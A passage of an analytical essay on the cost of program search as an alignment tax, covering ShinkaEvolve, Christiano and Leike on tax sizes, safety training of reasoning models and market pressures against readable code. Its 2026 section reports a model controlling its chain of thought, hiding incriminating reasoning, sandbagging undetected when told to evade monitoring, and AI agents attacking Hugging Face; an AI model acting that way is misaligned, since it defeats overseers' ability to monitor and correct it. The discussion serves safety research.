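ShinkaEvolve saves samples in three ways. It revises programs that score well but have few descendants, so it doesn't keep returning to the same one. It rejects near-copies of earlier programs before testing them. And it tracks which language models have produced improvements and calls those more often. In Lange and colleagues' tests, rejecting near-copies helped a great deal, while asking another model to judge novelty added little.

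They used even fewer rounds on other problems. They ran only 30 to improve a formula for training language models, because scoring each version meant training a small model. Another search ran for 75 rounds and produced a program for solving competition mathematics problems, but that program calls a language model seven times per problem. People can read how the program divides the work but can't inspect the reasoning inside each call, and every use costs money.

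Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve in Action* reports that a team in a 2025 programming contest used ShinkaEvolve to speed up its code about tenfold, running 320 trials for around $60. Each trial cost about 19 cents, hundreds of times as much as a FunSearch sample, but the whole search cost far less than FunSearch's. The search had an advantage because it started from a program the team had written by hand, according to Akiba, a team member who also works at Sakana AI. In another contest, Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on a winning entry by a different agent.

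Other groups report similarly small searches. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used 64 proposals per run from a small Claude model to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *TurboEvolve* (2026) requests several candidates in one model call and claims better results for the same spending. *FrugalEvo* (2026) proposes judging such systems by how quickly the best score rises as spending increases, up to a fixed budget.

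It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems with simple ones at equal budgets, and in every setting at least one simple method did as well or better. On mathematical bounds, changing the space of programs improved results, but simple and complex methods searched a given space about equally well. In the mobile-network study, however, repeated prompting soon stopped helping while evolution kept improving the results. Lange and colleagues also found that starting again from the first program each time worked worst. Either way, the search needs few samples by the standards of 2023, probably in large part because models are stronger.

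### When the search pays

Program search is the cheaper choice when an automatic evaluator can score candidates at low cost, the task stays the same, and people need the answer many times. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the evaluator should measure how good a candidate is, not just whether it passes. They exclude theorem proving because it is hard to score how close a failed proof came. Tasks that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

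An evaluator may be expensive to write even if it costs little to run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints led to valid solutions. If that labour costs $20,000 and each use of the program saves $0.20, it takes 100,000 uses to recover the cost of the labour alone.

The more often people use a program, the less time its task has to stay the same for the program to be worth finding. *SysLLMatic* (2025) calculates the break-even time for a system that uses language models to make existing software more efficient. At 50 runs a day, the time saved by optimising a biology library makes the optimisation break even in eight days, while a barcode reader takes 7.2 months. If the barcode reader's code changes substantially every six months, its optimisation never breaks even at that rate of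 use. At 500 runs a day, both break even within a month.

Program search can fail at perception tasks even when all three conditions are met. Labelled photographs make it easy to test a cat recogniser with little compute, cats don't change, and a phone may run the recogniser thousands of times. But nobody knows how to write a short program that tells cats from dogs by the colours of the pixels, so sampling more candidates is unlikely to help. Like a program found by search, a neural network only has to be trained once and then takes little compute to run.

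Open-ended conversation suits this approach poorly for different reasons. No automatic test can reliably score advice to a grieving friend. The next message will probably need a different answer, so a program written for one reply is unlikely to be reused. Some parts of a conversation do repeat, though. A shop's chatbot could use a language model to interpret a refund request and a program to decide whether the customer qualifies. Staff could then read and test the refund rule, but they still couldn't inspect how the model had interpreted the message.

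## How the cost of program search compares with other alignment taxes

The extra resources spent on getting a program that people can read are one kind of alignment tax. An alignment tax is the extra resources an aligned or safer system needs, or the capability it loses, compared with the best alternative that lacks the safety property. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI and rationality, counts developer time, computing, money and lost performance. It describes two extremes: no tax, where alignment loses no performance and so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all of the system's performance. A hand-built language imposes the maximum tax on any puzzle it cannot express, and may impose almost none on the rest.

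### Christiano's two responses

According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* summarizes two responses that Christiano distinguishes. People can try to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. They can also try to reduce the tax, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Making program search more efficient would advance an algorithm whose rules people can already read, while research on interpreting network weights tries to make existing opaque algorithms readable.

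Lowering the alignment tax also makes it easier to get developers to accept it. In a set of slides, Christiano (2017) proposes building an aligned version of whatever AI systems turn out to work. If researchers can't do this, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. The problem then becomes legal and political, and its difficulty depends on how close the researchers got. A government could probably enforce a 20% tax more easily than a 2,000% one.

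Christiano's *desiderata for ai alignment* explains why the size of an alignment tax matters. A developer can't adopt an uncompetitive technique alone, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems.

His essay *ai control on cheap* describes how the tax might stay small. An overseer, helped by AI assistants, might spend hours evaluating a decision that the system made in a minute. But this happens only during training, and afterwards the system acts with no added cost. Nor does the overseer have to evaluate every training decision. The system receives a cheap reward R each time, and in a random fraction ε of trials the overseer also provides a careful rating A, which adds a correction of (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

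R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A.

Suppose R is 0.6, A is 0.5 and ε is 1/100. The correction is −10 in one trial out of 100, which lowers the average reward by 0.1, to the correct 0.5. If a careful rating costs 20 times as much as an ordinary trial, training becomes 20% more expensive. But rare, large corrections make training noisy, so ε can be very small only if R is already a good approximation of A.

Christiano aims for an additive overhead, which doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem or the capability of the system. A fixed cost of $10 million adds 10% to a system that costs $100 million and 0.1% to one that costs $10 billion. The overhead of program search isn't fixed when every puzzle is new, because each puzzle requires another search and harder puzzles require longer ones.

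The essay also suggests that an aligned system with a tenth of its rival's efficiency could oversee and train an efficient aligned system. This idea only partly applies to program search. Developers can train a direct predictor on puzzles generated by programs, as NVARC did, but the resulting predictor, though efficient, has no program to read. SOAR still produces readable programs, because it uses the results of earlier searches to train a model to write better ones. Later searches are still necessary but take less compute.

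### Leike's three kinds of tax

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the costs of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

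Leike proposes measuring the performance tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs to recover its lost performance. If the model always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He puts the tax at 40% if the model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.

This measure works well for the sampling in program search. Pang's Python-writing system costs about 100 times as much per puzzle as Cognizant's similarly accurate network, a tax of nearly 10,000%. On DiG-bench, Schema's program of the game cut GPT-6 Astra's cost per completed level by about 15%, a tax of −15%.

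AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides competitiveness differently, into performance, cost and date, and this division describes hand-built languages better. AlexNot is very competitive on cost, at a small fraction of a cent per puzzle, but not on performance.

The development tax includes the work of writing operations for a hand-built language, solving puzzles by hand, as Li and colleagues did for 160 of them, and building a safe environment for running generated code. Leike observes that improving the alignment of a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. Writing operations by hand likewise takes the same effort however many puzzles the system attempts.

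The deployment delay caused by ordinary alignment training has been falling. Leike says the process took about nine months for GPT-3 but later fell to about three because his team could reuse data and code. He doesn't expect the delay to keep falling automatically, since future models will do work that people struggle to evaluate and will need new training methods. The closest equivalent in program search is the many months some experts spent defining a suitable problem for AlphaEvolve.

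Leike's scheme fits the time spent waiting for a search less well, because the wait recurs with every task and so resembles a slower product more than a late release. None of his three kinds of tax covers the time people spend reading programs.

### Early measurements: small losses and some gains

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a simple way of aligning a language model. They put a 4,600-word prompt before each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They ran models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. The prompt also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a language test, by an amount that didn't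 depend much on model size. Changing how the questions were formatted affected Lambada scores far more than the prompt did.

The prompt also had a running cost, because it took up space and computing in every conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a new model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original made with it. If C is the prompt and X is ordinary text, training minimizes

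D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)),

where D measures how far the new model's predictions p are from the original model's predictions p₀. This replaced a cost per conversation with a single training run. People who compared the two preferred the model with the actual prompt about 53% of the time, so little was lost.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an ancestor of today's chatbots. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that this network rated highly. The procedure lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation.

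Mixing in some of the original pretraining reduced these losses on every test and raised the sentence completion score above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Penalizing the model more strongly for departing from its starting point worked less well.

The benefits were much larger than these losses for the work customers wanted done. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike therefore considers the alignment tax on usability strongly negative.

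Training InstructGPT also took little extra computing. The imitation and reinforcement stages used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing a million billion operations per second completes in a day.) Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's whole development cost, including staff and contractors, was 5–20% of GPT-3's.

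The alignment tax seems to be lower for larger models. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a finding that models under about 10 billion parameters lose capabilities in alignment training, while larger models can learn alignment along with other skills.

A low figure may also reflect the choice of test. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) reports that after models were trained to decline questions they can't answer, one automatic judge's helpfulness rating fell from 5.56 to 5.54 out of 10, and another's from 8.62 to 8.61. But the test used tasks such as summarizing and creative writing. A model that declines too often would lose more on factual questions, which this test left out.

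### The safety tax on reasoning models

Measured losses became much larger in 2025, when researchers added safety training to models that had learned to reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions. One version learned from refusals preceded by a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and the other from SafeChain, a collection of examples with long reasoning.

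Each accuracy figure below is the average of three tests of mathematics and science. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
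| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but also erased all the model's gains from reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Each training run took less than 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 processors, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

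Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but their results vary a lot between models. After SafeChain training, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on a graduate-level science test, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost little because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and so resembled its own reasoning.

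Researchers disagree on whether the tax can reach zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, and finds that the remedies reduce it but leave a slight loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead defines the change in reasoning performance as

Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before),

where J is the model's performance. A tax exists only if Δ is negative. For s1.1-32B, Δ was −30.9 points with short refusals and −7.1 with SafeChain. The method in *SAVeR²* aims to keep Δ at zero or above. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can verify.

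*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the examples with short reasoning did by far the most damage, so length can't be the only factor.

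### Paying for reasoning that people can follow

OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is closer to the interpretability tax, because it is the cost of seeing more clearly how a model reached its answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer can replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is about as capable and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. If it cost a quarter as much per token but wrote six times as many tokens, the tax would be 50%.

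Some of that running cost might move into training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method for training a model to keep information about its output in its reasoning. The method made safety-related behavior easier to predict on three benchmarks, even for models that had not been deliberately made harder to monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the legibility of a model's reasoning, meaning that a person can follow it, from its coverage, meaning that it contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. Several leading models did well on both, though the test doesn't show how well monitoring works against a model that is trying to evade it.

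A program completely covers how it computes its answer, because the computer uses nothing else. A reasoning trace may not, since a model may write one rule and follow another. But programs can be hard to read, as with the compiler-generated code that AlphaEvolve edited. A program also doesn't show why the model proposed it, which a trace may partly explain.

### Why the sizes differ so much

Training for helpfulness or safety changes a model's behavior on every later request, so the training cost is spread over all of them. If the training costs $1 million and the model answers a billion requests, the training costs a tenth of a cent per request. A program search that adds ten cents to each of a billion new tasks costs $100 million. This is the main reason InstructGPT's alignment training could add 1.8% in computing, while a program-writing system may cost many times as much as its rival.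 Reusing a program narrows the difference.

Program search also provides a different kind of assurance than safety training does. Safety training makes bad answers rarer, and the developer estimates how rare by testing a sample. After training with short refusals, s1.1-32B still answered eight of 1,000 harmful questions harmfully, and nobody could identify the part of the network responsible. People can read, test and repair a program, but this gives assurance about only one task, and a program that fits every demonstration pair can still be wrong.

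A low alignment tax for other methods doesn't mean program search is wasteful, because a company may need both. Readable code can still do something harmful, and a well-behaved model can make a mistake that people would find only if the code were readable.

### Rudin: the trade-off may be a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. The paper reprints a US military research program's diagram, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, and labels it fictional. Rudin argues that belief in this trade-off has kept many researchers from trying to build interpretable models.

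*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when one considers the full process of turning data into knowledge. People who understand a model can find and fix problems in it or the data, then retrain it. Researchers using FunSearch did something similar when they noticed a symmetry in one program and used it to find a better solution.

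One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret, so only its designers can inspect it. Disclosing such a formula might make it readable with no loss of accuracy, but disclosure isn't enough to make a neural network readable.

The usual reply is that Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tabular data, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. She limits her claim in this way in the 2018 paper, where she calls the smooth trade-off atypical in applications "with meaningful features". A raw ARC grid has up to 900 coloured cells, and a single cell means little, so the solver first has to find the objects, symmetries or repeated patterns that matter.

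Results on ARC partly support both sides. The inspectable method won the 2020 contest using meaningful features that people had supplied by hand as the operations of a small language. Direct prediction did better on rules that depend on perception, which is where we should expect a trade-off if the reply is right.

Rudin and her colleagues also accept that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (using few terms or rules), particularly for extremely small models. Programs for ARC are usually a few dozen lines long, while the networks they compete with have millions or billions of weights. Longer programs with more special cases might recover some accuracy, but they would be harder to read.

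Her point about effort matters when interpreting contest results. After test-time training won in 2024, leading teams put much of their work into improving it, so part of the 2025 gap may exist because they neglected program search. But neglect doesn't explain the whole gap, since Trelis put months into writing Python and still did better with a small opaque network.

### How large a tax each would accept

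Christiano thinks society could cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive, because society has some ability to coordinate and some other safeguards. He still prefers to aim for no extra cost, since he suspects that many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies will turn out to be completely impractical.

Leike is stricter about commercial products, warning that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch to another company's model. Ouyang and colleagues give no number, but say that people might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Askell and colleagues don't set a limit either, but caution that methods more intensive than their prompt may have a higher tax.

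Rudin wants an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions, a position that doesn't translate into a percentage. She would use an opaque model mainly during research, for example to find out what accuracy is achievable, and measuring the interpretability tax also requires an opaque baseline of this kind. She concedes that some fields might turn out to need a complete black box.

A system that writes programs and costs nine or 100 times as much as its rival is far too expensive for general use on one-off tasks by either Leike's or Christiano's standard. Schema on DiG-bench would meet both standards, as would a scheduling rule that a company runs millions of times.

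Leike allows much higher taxes for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems don't have to compete for customers. If the research needed for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without a tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a developer could afford. He thinks even a 100-fold cost could be acceptable in some cases. In this example, that would equal the whole development budget, so the research would have to be cheaper to begin with. If it would otherwise cost 0.1% of the budget, a 100-fold increase would bring it to 10%. These figures would not hold if taxes compounded from one generation of models to the next.

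Leike thinks delay still matters for such research, because developers would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment work fell behind. This puts refinement loops at a disadvantage, because extra machines can't speed them up.

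## Whether competition erodes the preference for programs

Leike tolerates high taxes in alignment research because that research has no customers to lose. Most AI systems do have customers, and a simple argument predicts that their developers will give up inspectable programs:

1. Systems that write programs cost more than their best opaque rivals, or score lower.
2. Buyers choose mainly by price and score.
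3. Developers who keep paying the extra cost lose customers, and with them the money to improve their systems.
4. Programs therefore survive only where they cost nothing extra or where a rule requires them.

### Weak points in the argument

The claim about cost is true for many one-off puzzles but not for programs that people reuse, and it wasn't true for Schema on DiG-bench. Outside ARC, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) says that the difference in performance between opaque and explainable models is often small, and that whoever deploys an algorithm chooses how opaque it is.

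Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. But some buyers never see the cost of an individual task. The research company SemiAnalysis, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, estimates that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Ultra allows up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices developers pay. A subscriber well below that limit could run a program search that uses ten times as many tokens without paying more. Anthropic would bear the extra cost, so a seller may want to drop the search even if no buyer has complained.

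The highest-scoring system doesn't always win the most customers either. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) models competition between companies that offer classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into categories. It concludes that simply maximising accuracy is probably a poor strategy, and that a company does better by weighting cases to account for its competitors. Program-writers and direct predictors tend to solve different puzzles, so a program-writer with a lower overall score might still attract buyers whose problems its rivals get wrong. The model assumes that buyers are well informed and choose carefully, which is often untrue of real buyers.

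*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) claims that economic and competitive pressures routinely override the case for transparency. It notes that open-source language models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months, and treats this lag as a sign of how valuable restricted access is. The lag is weak evidence about readable rules, because an open model's weights are as hard to read as a closed model's.

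The conclusion also leaves out a commercial advantage of opacity. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that explanations tend to reveal a company's formula. If a lender tells applicants that it refuses everyone with two missed payments and an income below $30,000, a competitor can copy the rule. Kahn also notes that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train a smaller model on its output. A company might therefore keep its rules unreadable even if readable ones added nothing to its computing costs.

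On the other side, a readable program can save the buyer money, and the argument leaves this out too.

### An example with two developers

Suppose developer A predicts answers directly and charges $1.00 per task, while developer B writes programs and charges $1.30. Both get 2% of tasks wrong. Checking B's program costs the buyer another $0.10 per task and catches half of its errors in time to fix them. If an error that gets through costs L dollars, the average cost per task is

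A: 1.00 + 0.02L

B: 1.30 + 0.10 + 0.01L.

B is cheaper when 0.01L is more than 0.40, so the choice flips at L = $40. In general, if a fraction e of tasks goes wrong and inspection catches a share s of the errors, the buyer should choose the program-writer when

e × s × L > tax + cost of inspection.

| Situation | Losses avoided by inspection | Extra cost of B | Cheaper for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
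| An error costs $50 | $0.50 | $0.40 | B |
| An error costs $10 | $0.10 | $0.40 | A |
| An error costs $50, but only 0.5% of tasks go wrong | $0.125 | $0.40 | A |
| An error costs $50, but the buyer bears only 60% of it | $0.30 | $0.40 | A |
| An error costs $50, but B has lost 90% of its business | $0.50 | $0.85 | A |

When models make fewer errors, inspection has fewer to catch. If the error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, this buyer will still choose B only if B's extra cost falls to less than a third of what it was. That could happen, because stronger models also need fewer samples to find a working program.

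In the fourth row, other people, such as rejected loan applicants, bear 40% of the losses. B still has the lower total cost, $1.90 against $2.00, but the buyer saves ten cents by choosing A. A liability rule that made the buyer bear more than 80% of the losses would make B cheaper for the buyer.

The last row shows how losing some customers can cause B to lose more. B's price includes five cents per task to cover $5 million of development, spread over 100 million tasks. If buyers with inexpensive errors leave and only ten million tasks remain, development costs 50 cents per task. B then also loses the buyers whose errors cost $50, although the program was worth the earlier price to them.

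Reusing a program can eliminate the extra cost of preferring programs. If one program handles two tasks, the buyer pays B $1.30 for it and spends $0.10 checking it, for a total of $1.40, while A charges $2.00 for two answers.

### Buyers and rules that demand a readable system

In the 1990s, a group of US researchers chose a less accurate model because they could read it, though no rule required them to. They had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network rated the first as the greater risk 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, did so 77% of the time. But a readable set of rules learned from the same kind of data treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, when asthma patients had actually done well because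 hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, later recounted that they chose the formula because they couldn't tell what similar mistakes the network had learned.

An undetected error in that project could have killed someone, so L in the two-developer example would be very large. Buyers don't always make the same choice when the stakes are similar. US courts use COMPAS, whose formula is secret, even though its errors can affect how long someone spends in prison. The defendant, not the court, bears most of that loss. Google bears its own losses, and it counted readability in favour of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, but that rule also performed better than the neural alternative.

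Regulation could create demand for inspectable programs even if buyers don't. *Brokerage in the Black Box* reports that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act contained stringent interpretability requirements for high-risk systems. Whether such requirements favour programs depends on what regulators accept as compliance. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that companies can usefully disclose a system's objectives or training data even when nobody can explain the model itself. If regulators accept that kind of disclosure, developers can comply without switching to readable programs.

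Even a rule that requires faithful explanations may leave the formula partly hidden. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* proposes giving each person an accurate explanation while limiting how much of the formula the explanations reveal. It suggests credit scoring, insurance and rental applications as uses. This would remove one commercial objection to interpretable models, but outsiders could no longer inspect the whole formula.

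### Replacement by an opaque rival

The simplest way for programs to disappear is for buyers to switch to a system that never writes any. Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024) that deep learning alone would not be enough to win ARC Prize. Direct predictors won the contest in 2024 and 2025, and by July 2026 commercial models without an added program search were scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

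The computer scientist Rich Sutton sees a long-running pattern of this kind, the "bitter lesson". As Scientific American summarises it, researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to build human insights into machines, only for systems with more data and computing power to overtake them. For example, chess programs trained on human strategies lost to programs that learned from large numbers of games. Many researchers think Sutton overstates his case. Even if he is right, he favours search and learning, and a language model that samples thousands of programs uses both. His lesson is a stronger objection to a hand-built language such as AlexNot's.

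Program-writing systems have also not been fully replaced. A code-writing agent won the first interim prize on ARC-AGI-3, and investors still support alternatives, including neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or code. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left leading AI companies to pursue such ideas, though it finds little hard evidence that making models larger will soon stop working.

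### Absorption into the model

Program search could also vanish into the network that once guided it. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested this in 2024, in a comment on Greenblatt's GPT-4o search. His suggestion has three stages, which the blue-and-red puzzle can illustrate:

1. A search finds a working program, and a computer runs it to produce the answer.
2. Developers train a model on sequences that contain the puzzle, the program and the answer. The model then writes out the program for a new puzzle and fills in the coloured cells itself, without running anything.
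3. Further training removes the program from the output, and the model writes only the cells.

Each stage after the search makes the answer harder for readers to check. When the model writes a program but doesn't run it, the answer may not follow from the program, but a reader can find out by running the code. Once training has removed the program, readers can no longer make this check.

Competition favours systems that leave out the program. If a program takes 500 tokens and a 10-by-10 answer grid takes about 100, omitting the program cuts the output from about 600 tokens to about 100. A developer who sells at a fixed price per puzzle would keep most of the saving.

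ARC Prize expects harness ideas to move inside commercial models. The Decoder reports a precedent in step-by-step reasoning, which began as a trick users put in their prompts before OpenAI built it into o1.

Other evidence suggests that strong models need fewer written steps even when nobody trains the steps away. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models were better at solving problems without a chain of thought (written step-by-step reasoning) when their underlying network had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted ordinary text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also helped. A developer who simply trains a better model may therefore end up with one that writes out less of its reasoning. However, the finding concerns reasoning in general and doesn't show that any developer has trained a model out of writing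 Python programs.

GPT-5.2 performs better with a Python interpreter, which suggests that running code remains useful even to a model that can work without it. While that advantage lasts, developers have a reason to keep the code, whether or not they show it to customers.

### Code that nobody reads

A company can keep its programs and still lose most of the benefit of being able to inspect them. Suppose it generates a million new programs a day and reading one takes five minutes. Reading them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. About 100 people could read 1% of them, and would on average see one in every hundred faulty programs.

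Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows that code can be valuable to a company without being easy to read. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the tool's source code leaked, points to a central file of 3,167 lines that matches patterns with conventional code instead of a neural network. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote the piece and has long argued for hybrid systems, takes this to mean that Anthropic found language models too erratic for the job, though he also calls the code a mess. Customers had no access to the code before the leak, so writing it in conventional form protected them only to the extent that Anthropic's own engineers read it.

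Unread code is still better than no code, because people can go back to it when something goes wrong. Investigators have already used reasoning text this way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that stores its programs can investigate in the same way, and can also rerun the programs to reproduce the fault.

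### Where code pays for itself

Developers have reason to keep code that raises accuracy, lowers running costs or makes faults easier to fix, even if they don't care about inspection. Schema's checked programs raised accuracy and lowered running costs on DiG-bench, and Google's engineers valued how easily they could fix faults in AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a Tufts University study in which a hybrid system succeeded 95% of the time on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The opaque systems it was compared with reached 34% and used nearly 100 times as much energy. The puzzle suits explicit rules well, so the result probably doesn't extend to tasks whose rules are hard to state.

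To use such advantages, Case and Danger propose "business-incentive-gradient-compatible" ways for language models to convert themselves into neurosymbolic hybrids. In "Coding Agent, Code Thyself", they propose combining a language model with AlexNot and DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds a library of reusable program parts as it solves problems. The term "incentive gradient" implies that each step toward readable code should pay for itself, so that a company would take it even if it didn't care about safety.

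For repetitive work this is plausible, since reusing a program can soon cost less than calling a model each time. But whether the seller also benefits depends on how it charges. A company that charges by the token loses revenue when a customer's program replaces a million model calls, while one that sells flat-rate subscriptions saves money. Case and Danger list the proposal among their plans for future research and have not yet shown that companies would adopt it. An incentive to write and run code also doesn't give companies a reason to read it or let customers read it.

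### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026, reports about the design of GPT-6 Astra raised the question of whether a leading developer would give up readability to save computing. Kahn explains that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of the model. An ordinary reasoning model writes each step as text before starting the next. A looped transformer passes information through the same block of its network several times without writing anything in between, so people can't read the intermediate steps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

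According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If so, a developer who refused to use them would need two to ten times as much computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the method so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. This suggests that OpenAI gave up some of the possible savings in computing, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

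OpenAI released Astra even though it is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, and it extended its monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, "with significant compute cost".

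Competition is only one cause of the loss of readability. In its November research, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, partly because better networks need fewer written steps and partly because some kinds of training make it easier for models to control their reasoning text. A company with no rivals would face the same effects if it kept building stronger models.

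Staff who want readable reasoning may also have less influence than the published goals suggest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a third safety employee. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been raising concerns about the legibility of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. The three dispute this account, so the case is poor evidence about how OpenAI weighs readability against performance.

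Developers' promises to slow down are similarly mixed evidence. In February Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally, which fits the prediction that a company will avoid a burden its rivals don't share. OpenAI later accepted such a burden. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused internal training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and adopted requirements that slow its releases. But it did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when releasing another unsafe model could have been very expensive.

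None of these decisions involved a choice between writing a program and predicting an answer directly. Readable reasoning gives weaker assurance than a program. A pause causes delay and monitoring adds computing to every request, while program search mainly requires extra samples on new tasks. A company could spend heavily on monitoring and still refuse to spend anything on readable programs.

By the end of the year, some of the people involved were looking for ways to make all developers accept the alignment tax together, which is the first of Christiano's two responses to it. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a five-part plan for AI legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had already urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. In the two-developer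 example, requiring programs from both A and B would remove A's 30-cent price advantage, but a standard for readable reasoning would not, because A could meet it by explaining its answers in English.
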